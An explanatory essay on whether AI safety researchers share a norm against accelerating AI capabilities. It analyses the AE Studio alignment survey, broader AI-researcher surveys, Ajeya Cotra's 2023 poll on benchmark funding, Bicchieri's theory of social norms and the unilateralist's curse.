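# How far AI safety researchers oppose speeding up AI capabilities: surveys, testimony and conduct

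## What counts as opposing faster AI, and how a norm can be measured

AI safety researchers try to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Many worry most about catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping terrorists kill on a large scale. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces this concern to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would lead to human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then gave the field a technical agenda. Safety researchers now work in universities, non-profits, government and frontier companies, the firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models.

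Many AI safety researchers believe that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, so we might expect them to refuse to help it advance. People inside and outside the field often speak as if there were a rule against doing so. Whether there is one depends a good deal on what we think the rule forbids.

### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to improve what AI systems can do, for instance by helping them write better code or learn the same things with less computation. Safety research is work meant to reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. It includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. A single project can be both capabilities and safety research, because the first is defined by its effect and the second by its aim.

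According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to show what nobody can make the system do. But the same training can serve both kinds of research, and the standard example came from OpenAI's own alignment team. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of internet text and often ignored instructions or made things up. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team adjusted the first model by trial and error until its answers scored well with the second.

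The result, InstructGPT, was safer than GPT-3 in several respects. When its answers had to stick to a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but it did no better on bias. It was also far more useful. The contractors preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

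An expert quoted in *Anonymous advice*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that training a model to be aligned can be called capabilities research, since aligned models are more useful. But the expert adds that such training gives a model little new understanding of the world, and that the danger comes from this understanding. Others care about usefulness because useful products bring in money for the next, larger model. Safety researchers call an unintended contribution to capabilities "capabilities spillover".

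Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how far progress in safety overlaps with progress in capabilities. They combined the results of a few dozen language models on ordinary ability tests into one capabilities score per model, then checked how closely scores on safety tests correlated with it. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a test of how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, compared with an average of 67.5% between pairs of ordinary ability tests. This comparison slightly overstates the finding, because a composite score is less noisy than a single test, but a supposed alignment measure was plainly tracking general ability. Abler models score better on some safety tests, but this does not prove that safety research makes models abler. It does make the "safety" label less reliable, because a company can train a bigger model and report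 the gain as safety. Ren and colleagues would therefore reserve the label for work that improves safety relative to general capability, which they call differential safety progress.

### The argument from time

The basic case against speeding up AI is that making a powerful system safe takes years of research, and capabilities advances that bring such a system sooner leave less of that research finished when it arrives.

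One of the experts in the 80,000 Hours collection gives a numerical example of how faster capabilities research could leave safety work unfinished. In it, a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) to study, and 10 years with one. Humanity has only five years between the first AGI and disaster. If work proceeds steadily at each rate, researchers solve half the problem in those five years and need ten years beforehand to solve the other half. With AGI ten years away, they finish just in time. If capabilities research shortens that to eight years, they reach only 90% of a solution, which may be worth nothing.

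Faster progress also shortens the time researchers have with each generation of AI systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if each generation is replaced twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use it for safety work, and that competition pulls people and computing power towards capabilities.

Whether moving faster is worthwhile depends heavily on how much an early year of safety research contributes compared with a late one. In the example above, an early year contributes half as much as a late year. If it contributed only a twentieth as much, losing two early years would mean losing 1% of the solution, and almost any benefit from moving faster could outweigh that. People who think useful safety research mostly requires experimenting on very capable models are, in effect, assuming a similarly low ratio.

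Accepting that safety research lags behind AI progress does not commit someone to a particular remedy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international conference of AI scientists, accepts that safety science is not keeping up with commercial progress and calls for faster investment in safety research. Someone could endorse all of this without wanting AI to slow down.

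### Five things a person may oppose

Even someone who does want AI to slow down still has to decide what to object to. There are at least five candidates:

- Doing pure capabilities research, such as finding a way to train a large model with half the computation.
- Doing safety research with capabilities spillover, as in the case of InstructGPT.
- Publishing results that speed others up, whatever the purpose of the original work. The corresponding virtue is publication restraint: withholding, delaying or narrowing the release of research because of its expected effects.
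- Working for a frontier company or funding one, even if the job or the grant has nothing to do with capabilities.
- The absence of a coordinated slowdown, meaning a deliberate reduction in the pace of AI development that companies or governments agree on. A pause is a slowdown to zero for a time.

A hypothetical researcher, Lena, turned down a well-paid job making model training more efficient because she thinks such work is wrong. She is comfortable working on a frontier company's safety team instead. Her research on human feedback makes the company's chatbot more popular, which she slightly regrets but accepts. Last year she accidentally discovered a way to speed up training and told nobody outside her team. She would welcome a treaty that slowed every company at once, but sees no point in her own employer stopping alone.

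Lena opposes pure capabilities research, opposes publication and favors a slowdown, but she accepts spillover and employment at a frontier company. If polled, she would agree that safety researchers should avoid advancing capabilities and disagree that they should avoid companies like hers. A journalist could write opposite stories from those two answers.

Real people also combine these positions. In the 80,000 Hours collection, one expert condemns anyone who publishes capabilities advances or releases models openly, but tells readers to look for jobs at AI companies that keep their research closed and do not push the frontier. Another has a rule of thumb against advancing capabilities but makes an exception for work done strictly in private. A third wishes AI companies would slow down but still recommends them to many people early in their careers as a place to learn.

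### What makes a rule a norm

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm more strictly than ordinary speech does. For a norm to exist, enough people must know of a rule and recognise the situations it covers. They must also prefer to follow it if they expect enough others to follow it and believe enough others think they should. Bicchieri calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. The normative expectation may come with an expectation of sanctions. For an informal rule, these range from gossip and open censure to ostracism.

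The conditional preference distinguishes a norm from a conviction. Lena would refuse the training job even if every colleague took one like it, so she is following her own moral rule. If a thousand people refused for the same reason, they would share a conviction but not a norm. Her friend Tom is following a norm, because he refuses on the grounds that people he respects refuse and would think less of him if he accepted. If he saw half of them leave for such jobs, he would go too.

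There is reason to expect many researchers like Tom. A researcher who turns down capabilities work gives up salary and perhaps influence, and barely delays AI progress if everyone else carries on, though restraint by nearly everyone might delay it considerably. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all had cooperated. On Bicchieri's account, a norm changes what people want in that situation, so that they prefer to hold back as long as they expect others to hold back and to think holding back is right. When they stop expecting this, they go back to pursuing their own interests.

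The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) notes that a norm does not usually need universal compliance and that the number of others who must comply varies from person to person, so no survey percentage settles whether a norm exists. The same article describes a rival definition by Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues, under which a norm exists when a significant share of a group holds the relevant attitude and a significant share knows this, however people behave. Suppose most safety researchers disapproved of working at frontier companies, and knew that most of their colleagues disapproved, but a large minority worked there anyway. There would be a norm by Brennan and colleagues' definition, but by Bicchieri's it might have collapsed. Bicchieri's definition is the better test of how far people hold back from speeding AI up, because it connects opinion to conduct.

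### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys can measure what respondents themselves think of capabilities research (the personal view) and what they believe the community thinks (the perceived view), which is close to Bicchieri's normative expectation. The two can differ widely. In a study from the early 1970s cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Mistakes like this can keep a rule in place, because people defer to a disapproval that few of them feel. Beliefs about what others think often govern what people do, so a survey limited to personal views may miss what matters most.

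A questionnaire could also test the conditional preference by asking respondents whether they would still refuse capabilities work if most of their colleagues took it up. Bicchieri proposes the same exercise for honesty, asking a truthful man what he would do in a world of liars. Interviews and open letters also give personal views and the reasons for them, but only from people who chose to speak or sign. If those people differ from the rest of the field, the result has selection bias.

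Conduct, meaning the jobs people take, the papers they release and the projects they fund, shows whether they comply with a norm. Compliance with a prohibition is hard to study because, as Bicchieri observes, one cannot tell from the absence of an act whether the prohibition explains it. A safety researcher who has never published a way to speed up training may be keeping one secret, or may never have found one. Breaches are more informative. If many safety researchers openly join frontier companies, their colleagues can hardly go on expecting one another to stay away, and this weakens the evidence that a norm against those jobs exists, whatever people say in surveys.

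Reactions to a breach are evidence of sanctions only if the critics object to the breach itself, rather than to some other failing of the person involved. Silence is weaker evidence against a norm than it seems, because Bicchieri allows that a group may not enforce its norms, and because punishing others can harm the person who does it. A junior researcher who hopes to work at a frontier company, for example, has a reason not to denounce those who already do.

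### Who belongs to the community

All of this assumes that there is a group that holds the norm. "The AI safety community" usually means the people who work on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, but there is no agreed list of them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus on what makes a research topic part of the field. They favour a broad definition that includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, and they show that safety researchers in practice often reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. A survey that used the broad definition would include many people whose main concern was never the argument from time.

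Even on the narrow definition, the numbers are uncertain. In early 2023, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* put the total at about 400 (range 200 to 1,000), plus some 800 in complementary roles. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 others. Its author describes the figure for each organisation as an intuitive guess, made after looking at team pages, LinkedIn and published research. At the frontier companies, the count covers teams that work on safety full time. One reader was surprised by the low counts for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the author conceded that many more staff there may work on safety some of the time.

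Whether those company employees are counted can decide the result. In an invented example, 60% of 800 researchers outside the companies think it wrong to work for one, as do 20% of 300 inside. Counting both groups turns the 60% majority into 49%, or 43% if there are really 600 insiders, with the same 20% opposed. A definition can also settle the question in advance. If anyone who takes up capabilities research stops counting as a member of the community, compliance will be perfect whether or not the norm influences anyone.

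The field's rapid growth also makes a norm harder to measure. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) cites an estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, more than the number who worked in the field full-time the year before. Newcomers can pick up a group's rules quickly, but people in a survey of mostly newcomers will have had much less time to do so than people in a survey of mostly veterans.

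Small samples of senior people also miss some views. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts and found the field more divided than an outsider might infer. When asked about the movement's mistakes, some named its support for the leading AI companies and others named its advocacy of a pause. McLean also approached the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential organisation that favours a halt to developing more advanced AI, but none of the staff he contacted was available. The interviews therefore probably understate the strongest opposition to faster AI, though no one can tell by how much from the 17 interviews alone.

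## What alignment researchers say in surveys, and what they think their colleagues say

In early 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. It asked what they thought of each statement and what they believed their colleagues thought of it, so the answers bear directly on whether a norm exists.

### The AE Studio survey

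AE Studio invited alignment researchers to fill in an anonymous form in a forum post, *Survey for alignment researchers*, and offered to donate $40 to a safety organisation of each respondent's choice. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) published the results that May in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Most respondents were under 30, and 84% were men. About 40% had been in the field for two years or more, and 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Some respondents named their employers, which included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but not Google DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

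After a long set of personality questions, respondents rated statements about alignment on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each statement began first with "I think" and later with "I think the community believes". The relevant answers are below.

| Statement | Respondents' own view | Their guess at the community's view |
|---|---|---|
| "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done" | Mostly disagree | Agree |
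| "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals" | Mostly disagree | Agree |
| AGI will arrive within five years | Mostly disagree | Agree |
| "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development" | More than 60% agree | No comparison given |

Berg and colleagues give a percentage in their text only for the last of these. They write that opinion on the first two leans "fairly strongly" towards seeing the two kinds of work as compatible, and show the details only in charts. The anonymised answers are public in *alignment-survey-dashboard*, an online code repository, so anyone can count them.

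The statement about pausing combines two policies, a dramatic slowdown and a complete pause, and a person might want the first but think the second foolish. When a reader complained about this, Berg replied that the aim was to learn whether researchers found the current pace of capabilities progress acceptable. Read that way, the 60% measures dissatisfaction with the pace more than support for any policy. The statement also doesn't specify who would slow down, so Lena, the hypothetical researcher who wants a treaty but sees no point in her employer stopping alone, could reasonably agree or disagree.

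Some respondents who disagreed with a pause may still have disliked the current pace, but worried about the government power needed to enforce a pause. Berg and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict each answer from the personality and moral questions, and the most useful predictor of views on a pause was how highly a respondent valued individual liberty.

### Wanting a slowdown while accepting spillover

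The first statement in the table is so strict that almost anyone could reject it, including researchers who want AI to slow down. For example, someone doing interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, might notice that part of the model wastes computation, and so find a way to make training cheaper. Even a 1% chance of this counts as "some probability", and nearly all alignment research that involves experiments on real models carries some chance of speeding up AI. Respondents who would accept a 1% chance of spillover but not a 30% chance had to disagree with the statement, as did those who would accept any chance, however high.

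The second statement is even less relevant to what researchers ought to do. Two goals are mutually exclusive if nobody can achieve both, and InstructGPT was both safer and more useful than the model it came from. Someone could accept this and still wish that OpenAI had never trained InstructGPT.

Lena would reject both statements, although she opposes pure capabilities research and its publication. Even a researcher who strongly opposes pure capabilities research could answer as the majority did. Of the five things a person may oppose, these answers cover only safety research that spills over into capabilities and the absence of a slowdown. Berg and colleagues report nothing about the other three, which are pure capabilities research, publication and jobs at frontier companies.

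We also cannot tell from the totals how many people held both majority views. If 60% wanted a slowdown and 60% rejected the ban on spillover, the overlap could be from 20% to 60% of the sample.

Berg and colleagues think respondents believe that capabilities research is moving so fast that alignment research is unlikely to add much to it. This would fit both majorities, because a person who thinks AI is advancing very fast has a reason to want it slowed and a reason not to worry about a small addition. But Berg and colleagues do not report asking anyone how much spillover to expect. Respondents may instead have thought that spillover is large but worth accepting, or that somebody else would make the same discoveries a few months later. These beliefs would lead to different conduct. A researcher who tolerates spillover because it is small should object to the next InstructGPT, whereas one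 who thinks large spillover is worth accepting should not.

The survey also found that most respondents did not expect AGI within five years. This fits the explanation rather poorly, since people who thought capabilities research was moving at a reckless speed might be expected to predict AGI sooner. But progress can be very fast and AGI still a decade away. The public data would allow a rough test. If Berg and colleagues are right, the respondents who expected AGI soonest should have been the least worried about spillover.

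AE Studio has an interest in the answer, because a business that hopes to do alignment research and sell useful software is better off if its colleagues accept spillover. In *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer version of the results, the company wishes that funders would support far more for-profit businesses working on AI safety, and describes the gap between actual and predicted views on capabilities as "particularly interesting for our own alignment agenda". This interest is no reason to distrust the counts, which anyone can check, but it is a reason to examine the wording of the statements, which made it very easy to favour mixing the two kinds of research. AE Studio also notes that two respondents found these statements unclear.

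### How well 125 people represent the field

If AE Studio had drawn its 125 respondents at random, the 95% margin of error for the 60% figure would be 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/125) = 0.086, or about 9 percentage points either way. True support would then probably lie between 51% and 69%. If there were 600 alignment researchers at the time, the margin would be slightly smaller, about 8 points, because the sample would have included about a fifth of them.

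But AE Studio surveyed whoever answered a forum post rather than a random sample, and this could easily distort the results more than chance. Suppose the field had 500 researchers, of whom 225 (45%) wanted a slowdown and 275 did not. If a third of the first group and 18% of the second filled in the form, the sample would contain 75 supporters and 50 others. Measured support would be 60% instead of 45% because supporters were more likely to respond. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same bias, but its smaller margin of error would make it look more trustworthy.

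The donations give some clues about who was keen to answer. Of the 93 donations, 37 went to AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme that helps newcomers start research projects and was publicly short of money at the time. One respondent said he had heard of the survey through the camp's Slack channel and filled it in largely for the donation, though he was not sure he counted as an alignment researcher. Another reader gave up halfway because the form was too long and, in a comment on the results, predicted that other busy people would have done the same, leaving a sample of junior and less involved researchers.

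AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their alignment work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. This is good evidence that most respondents were not hobbyists. They could still have been junior, because someone with a grant and 18 months' experience may be near the start of a career. About a fifth of the sample had no funding, although the company had set out to survey researchers with grants.

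Seniority seems to make a difference. A respondent who filtered the public data found that about 55% of those who had published a paper supported a pause or slowdown, compared with about 75% of those who had not. If the sample contains too many junior people, support in the whole field is probably lower than the headline figure. It would not be much lower on these numbers, since support would be 57% even if 90% of the field had published. But the 55% figure has a margin of error of about 12 points if half the sample had published, so published researchers might be evenly split or slightly opposed.

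Correcting for other gaps in the sample, such as the apparent absence of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, could raise the figure. It seems likely that at least half of alignment researchers in early 2024 wanted AI development to slow sharply, but unlikely that nearly all did.

### When a group misjudges itself

Berg and colleagues were most surprised by how badly respondents predicted one another's views, which they describe as a false-consensus effect. That term normally means that people overestimate how many others agree with them. On capabilities, the respondents made the opposite mistake. Most rejected a strict rule but assumed that their colleagues accepted it, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The landlords who misjudged one another's views on unmarried couples are another example.

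A group can misjudge what its members think if the strictest ones talk the most and everyone else takes silence for agreement. Some of the respondents' written comments suggest that this could happen in alignment research. Berg and colleagues used a language model to summarise the comments. One complaint they drew from the summary was that the community is small, insular and too influenced by a few thought leaders.

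Respondents' other wrong guesses erred in the same direction. They thought their colleagues expected AGI sooner, and were less hopeful about making progress on alignment before then, than was actually the case. Someone whose picture of the field came from its gloomiest and most famous writers would make all of these mistakes. Respondents predicted quite accurately which research directions their colleagues found promising, so they were not simply bad at guessing.

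Alignment researchers' mistaken beliefs about their colleagues' views could sustain a norm against spillover. Suppose Tom, who follows the rules he thinks his colleagues hold, has an idea for an alignment project with a 5% chance of making training cheaper. He thinks the project is worth doing but drops it because he believes most alignment researchers would say such work should not be done. If most researchers are like Tom, they all drop such projects, and each can take the others' restraint as proof that they disapprove. All of Bicchieri's conditions for a norm could then hold even though hardly anyone agrees with the rule. Under the rival definition from Brennan and colleagues, there would be no norm, because too few people support the rule themselves.

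Such a norm would also be fragile, because Tom and others like him would have no reason left to hold back if they read the survey and believed it.

The survey supports only part of this account. Respondents guessed whether their colleagues think such research "should not be done", which is close to what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation. But Berg and colleagues report no question about the matching empirical expectation, that colleagues will avoid such research. Alignment researchers in 2024 could hardly have expected that, since InstructGPT had been public for two years and respondents included staff of the companies that were turning such methods into products.

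One reason to doubt the misprediction itself is that respondents had to describe the whole community with a single point on the scale. A person who believed that 55% of colleagues agreed with a statement and 45% disagreed might well choose "somewhat agree". If everyone did this, the guesses would look far more lopsided than the beliefs behind them. Berg and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest asking people to predict the full spread of answers. The single-point format probably does not explain the whole gap, since respondents were wrong about which side had the majority as well as how large it was.

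The other possibility is that the respondents guessed correctly about a community that the sample failed to represent. AE Studio ran a parallel survey of about 250 people active in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They rated work on AI risk as less promising than global health or animal welfare but predicted that the movement would favour AI risk, so they too seemed to misjudge their own group. But researchers with a much larger survey of the movement replied that, in their data, its most involved members did give AI risk a higher priority than either of the other two causes. If so, the guesses were roughly right and the sample was unusual. Berg answered that the two surveys had asked different questions, though he conceded that the larger one was the better guide to the movement's priorities.

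AE Studio recruited its alignment researchers in much the same way, so its sample could have the same problem. Published researchers were less keen on a pause, which is a small reason to doubt that the sample missed a large group of strict senior people. But the question about a pause is different from the one about spillover, and we would need a better sample to be sure.

### Compared with AI researchers at large

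AI researchers in general seem to think very differently from alignment researchers, so a majority of alignment researchers would be informative even if it were unrepresentative. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In October 2023 they asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally.

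| Preferred rate of progress | Share of AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

35% wanted slower progress and 39% wanted faster. Only 5% chose "much slower", the option closest to the "pausing or dramatically slowing" in AE Studio's statement, which 60% or more of alignment researchers agreed with. The form of the questions could explain some of this gap, since people choosing from five speeds may avoid the extremes, while people reading a single statement tend to agree with it. But the five-speed question told respondents to assume that every project would slow equally, which should have made slowing more attractive by removing the worry that more reckless rivals would pull ahead. Wording therefore seems unlikely to explain most of a gap this wide.

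AI researchers in general also see risks in the technology, so concern alone does not explain the difference. In the same survey, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%, and 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it has now. Many of them evidently want more safety research without wanting AI development to slow down. To support a slowdown, they would need a further reason, such as believing that safety research cannot catch up at the current pace. Alignment researchers tend to believe this. Berg and colleagues found that they generally did not think the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI.

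Critics say the survey attracted worried people. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, says she ignored her invitation and suspects that the people who accept are more junior or more eager to be heard. Grace and colleagues checked for such bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. If the critics are right, the share of AI researchers who want slower progress is probably below 35%, and alignment researchers differ from AI researchers as a whole even more than the surveys suggest.

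The following summer, a team at University College London (UCL) asked a similar question in a survey emailed to 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 replies, from about 4% of those invited. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The team expects some self-selection, and offered the survey only in English.

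One of their statements was "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 40% disagreed and 29% agreed. Anyone content with the current speed would have to disagree, because "as quickly as possible" is as extreme as "some probability", so the result does not show a plurality for slowing down. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, everyone except the 16% who wanted much faster progress could comfortably have disagreed with the statement.

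The UCL team also asked respondents what worried them most about AI. Existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent, came up in 3.4% of answers, and alignment and control in 4.0%. The speed of development came up in 1.6%, slightly more than the 1.0% who worried that progress might stall. Because respondents named only their main worry, these figures understate concern. They do suggest that few AI researchers organise their thinking about AI around its pace, whereas many alignment researchers do. The two groups may well differ on openness too, since most UCL respondents wanted advanced models to be open source.

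In *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's first report on the survey, 51% of AI researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues found that these respondents were much more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, though only 5% did so, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable. Taking AGI seriously seems to lead some people to want faster development and a much smaller number to worry most about existential risk or alignment. Those worried people are presumably the most likely to become alignment researchers.

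If so, most alignment researchers may support a slowdown more because of a conviction they brought to the field than because of a norm within it. People who already think AI is moving too fast go into alignment research, and they would still think so even if all their colleagues changed their minds.

### Since 2024

All three surveys predate the large gains in AI capabilities from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The alignment field has also grown so quickly that many of today's researchers probably joined after AE Studio sent out its survey. These newcomers might be less opposed to speeding up capabilities, because many of them hope to work at frontier companies, or more opposed, because they have watched AI improve so fast.

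More recent polls have mostly not tried to measure the whole field. In 2026 CaML, a research group, began polling both a small panel of researchers and readers of the Effective Altruism Forum on disputed questions in alignment. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* covers questions such as whether safety benchmarks will become useless and where the next dollar would do the most good. The panel has 15 people, so one person changing sides moves the result by 7 points. One reader objected that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how CaML defined its terms, the same problem AE Studio had with "some probability". CaML says it started the polls partly because the people it talks to have very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands, so alignment researchers still seem unsure what their colleagues think two years after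 AE Studio's survey.

A survey proposed in May 2026 would come closer to testing the norm. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests asking staff at the frontier companies, including the Chinese ones, whether they would pledge to stop capabilities work for some number of months if enough colleagues at every company signed too. The proposal's author was looking for someone else to run the survey. Practical obstacles include confirming that respondents work at the companies without letting their employers find out, and the risk that foreign staff who lost their jobs in a walkout could also lose their visas.

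Still, the question is useful because it would identify people who would stop if 500 colleagues did but not if only five did. None of the other surveys measured that conditional preference.

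## What senior figures say when asked about particular projects and practices

AE Studio asked its respondents about research with "some probability" of advancing capabilities, and each may have pictured a different project. Senior people in the field have also given their views on specific projects and company practices, which leaves less room for misunderstanding.

### A project expected to shorten timelines

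In the summer of 2023, Ajeya Cotra wanted to pay researchers to measure more accurately what language models can do in the real world. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work now named Coefficient Giving. The funder thought hardly any existing tests tracked progress towards the most extreme abilities, which many experts believed might be only years away. According to *Open Phil releases RFPs for LLM benchmarks and forecasting*, Open Philanthropy hoped better tests would reduce researchers' disagreements about near-term risks.

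Before going ahead, Cotra emailed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. She told them, "I expect this work to shorten timelines to superhuman AI." Cotra (2023) explains in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* that good measurements might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or help developers improve their training methods. She thought the benefits were larger, because measurements could convince people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and support precautions that take effect once models reach certain capabilities.

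Thirty people answered whether the project would be good or bad on balance, ignoring whatever else Cotra might do instead. Eleven said it was positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, one leaned negative, and nobody chose plain "negative". All 30 had just read an email saying that the project would probably bring superhuman AI closer, though not by how much.

These answers are less confident than they look. "Positive" meant that respondents were as sure as they ever get about debated questions of AI strategy, so someone who never goes above 55% on such questions could choose it at 55%. Cotra also asked for their first instinct. Sixteen people liked the idea, but 11 were torn.

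Eight respondents let Cotra publish their ratings. The independence score runs from 1 (almost entirely deferring to others) to 5 (having a well-developed view of one's own).

| Respondent | First instinct | Independence | Overall view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | Torn | 4 | Lean positive |
| Buck Shlegeris | Liked it | 3 | Lean positive |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Liked it | 5 | Positive |
| Evan Hubinger | Liked it | 4 | Lean positive |
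| Jonathan Uesato | Liked it | 5 | Positive |
| Michael Aird | Torn | 3 | Lean positive |
| Nate Soares | Torn | 5 | No idea |
| Oliver Habryka | Torn | 5 | Lean positive |

Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mostly doubted that the measurements would help, and in his published answer he does not complain that the project would speed AI up. He thought the measurements could give a false sense of security or miss the real problems, and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do if they revealed danger. He would rather have seen the effort go into hard limits on the capabilities of the current kind of AI. Measurements could help to set and enforce such limits, but he did not expect people to use them that way.

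Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, did worry about this, but his view depended on how the money was spent. Spending $5 million to train frontier models on a wide variety of games seemed bad to him, while smaller projects that adapted existing models for less than $1 million were probably good. Open Philanthropy later excluded projects to build more capable AI agents, which partly meets his condition. Habryka added that he was more confident that slowing AI down is good, and less confident that generic interpretability research is cost-effective or even beneficial. So although he wanted AI to slow down, he was surer of a project that its own sponsor expected to speed AI up than of interpretability, a central branch of safety research. His doubts about interpretability may have had as much to do with its cost as with the risk of advancing capabilities.

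Uesato was confident about Cotra's project but would have been more confident about tests limited to dangerous capabilities, which he thought were less likely to advance AI in general. Kokotajlo chose "positive" but wrote that he was not confident the project was good. He thought there was about an even chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time.

Most of these people accepted spillover in this case, but they don't seem to have thought it harmless. Cotra, a funder, believed that acceleration is bad, all else equal, and she probably would not have polled 47 colleagues first if she thought they did not care about it. The poll fits a rule weaker than a ban, that anyone who expects to speed up AI should have a good reason and check it with others.

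### The unilateralist's curse

Cotra ran the poll to guard against a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The problem arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides alone whether it would be good for the world.

Suppose ten funders separately consider a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that all ten turn it down is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one funds it. In general, if each of N people has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one acts on it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless, because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic, much as the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win an auction.

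Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share what they know, become more cautious when they realise that they are probably the keenest, or vote. If the ten funders went ahead only when at least six were in favour, the chance of funding the harmful project would drop from 65% to about 1 in 7,000.

That calculation assumes that the funders make their mistakes independently. If all ten took their opinion from one adviser who was wrong 10% of the time, they would all be wrong together 10% of the time, and voting would make no difference. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply to Bostrom and colleagues, similarly argues that the opinion of a majority that follows a single guru is little more informative than the guru's own. Cotra asked about independence partly for this reason, and 25 of the 30 rated themselves 4 or 5. But it is hard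 for people to know where their own views came from. Habryka gave himself a 5 but said he had learned a lot about these questions from Yudkowsky and people with similar views.

The curse also works in reverse when anyone can block a project. If ten people can each veto a good project, and each has a 10% chance of thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one of them vetoes it is again 65%. A norm under which safety researchers dropped any project that a respected colleague called too risky would therefore stop many good projects. Requiring a majority, as Cotra in effect did, protects against both mistakes.

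It is less clear who should get a vote. Bostrom and colleagues first consider a vote among everyone able to take the action, but note that this leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought using it was wrong. A vote on capabilities research held only among people who do it would likewise leave out those with the strongest objections, who would have gone elsewhere. Cotra polled a wider group, which included academics, company employees, policy specialists and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Her poll still left out non-specialists, even though faster AI affects them too.

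Some people reject the whole approach. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history contains many dissidents who were right to act alone, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people already face so much pressure to conform that they need no extra reason to hold back. On this view, anyone who wants to stop a project should point to a specific harm. One reader replied that new technologies increasingly have global effects that nobody can undo. Someone who believes this about AI will want more caution than the historical record alone would justify.

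### How much the 25 votes show

Seventeen of the 47 people did not answer. Even if all of them opposed the project, 25 of the 47 (53%) would still be in favour, so non-response alone cannot reverse the result. In that case, though, support would fall below half if two of the 25 supporters had answered insincerely. If half of the non-respondents were in favour, support would be about 71%.

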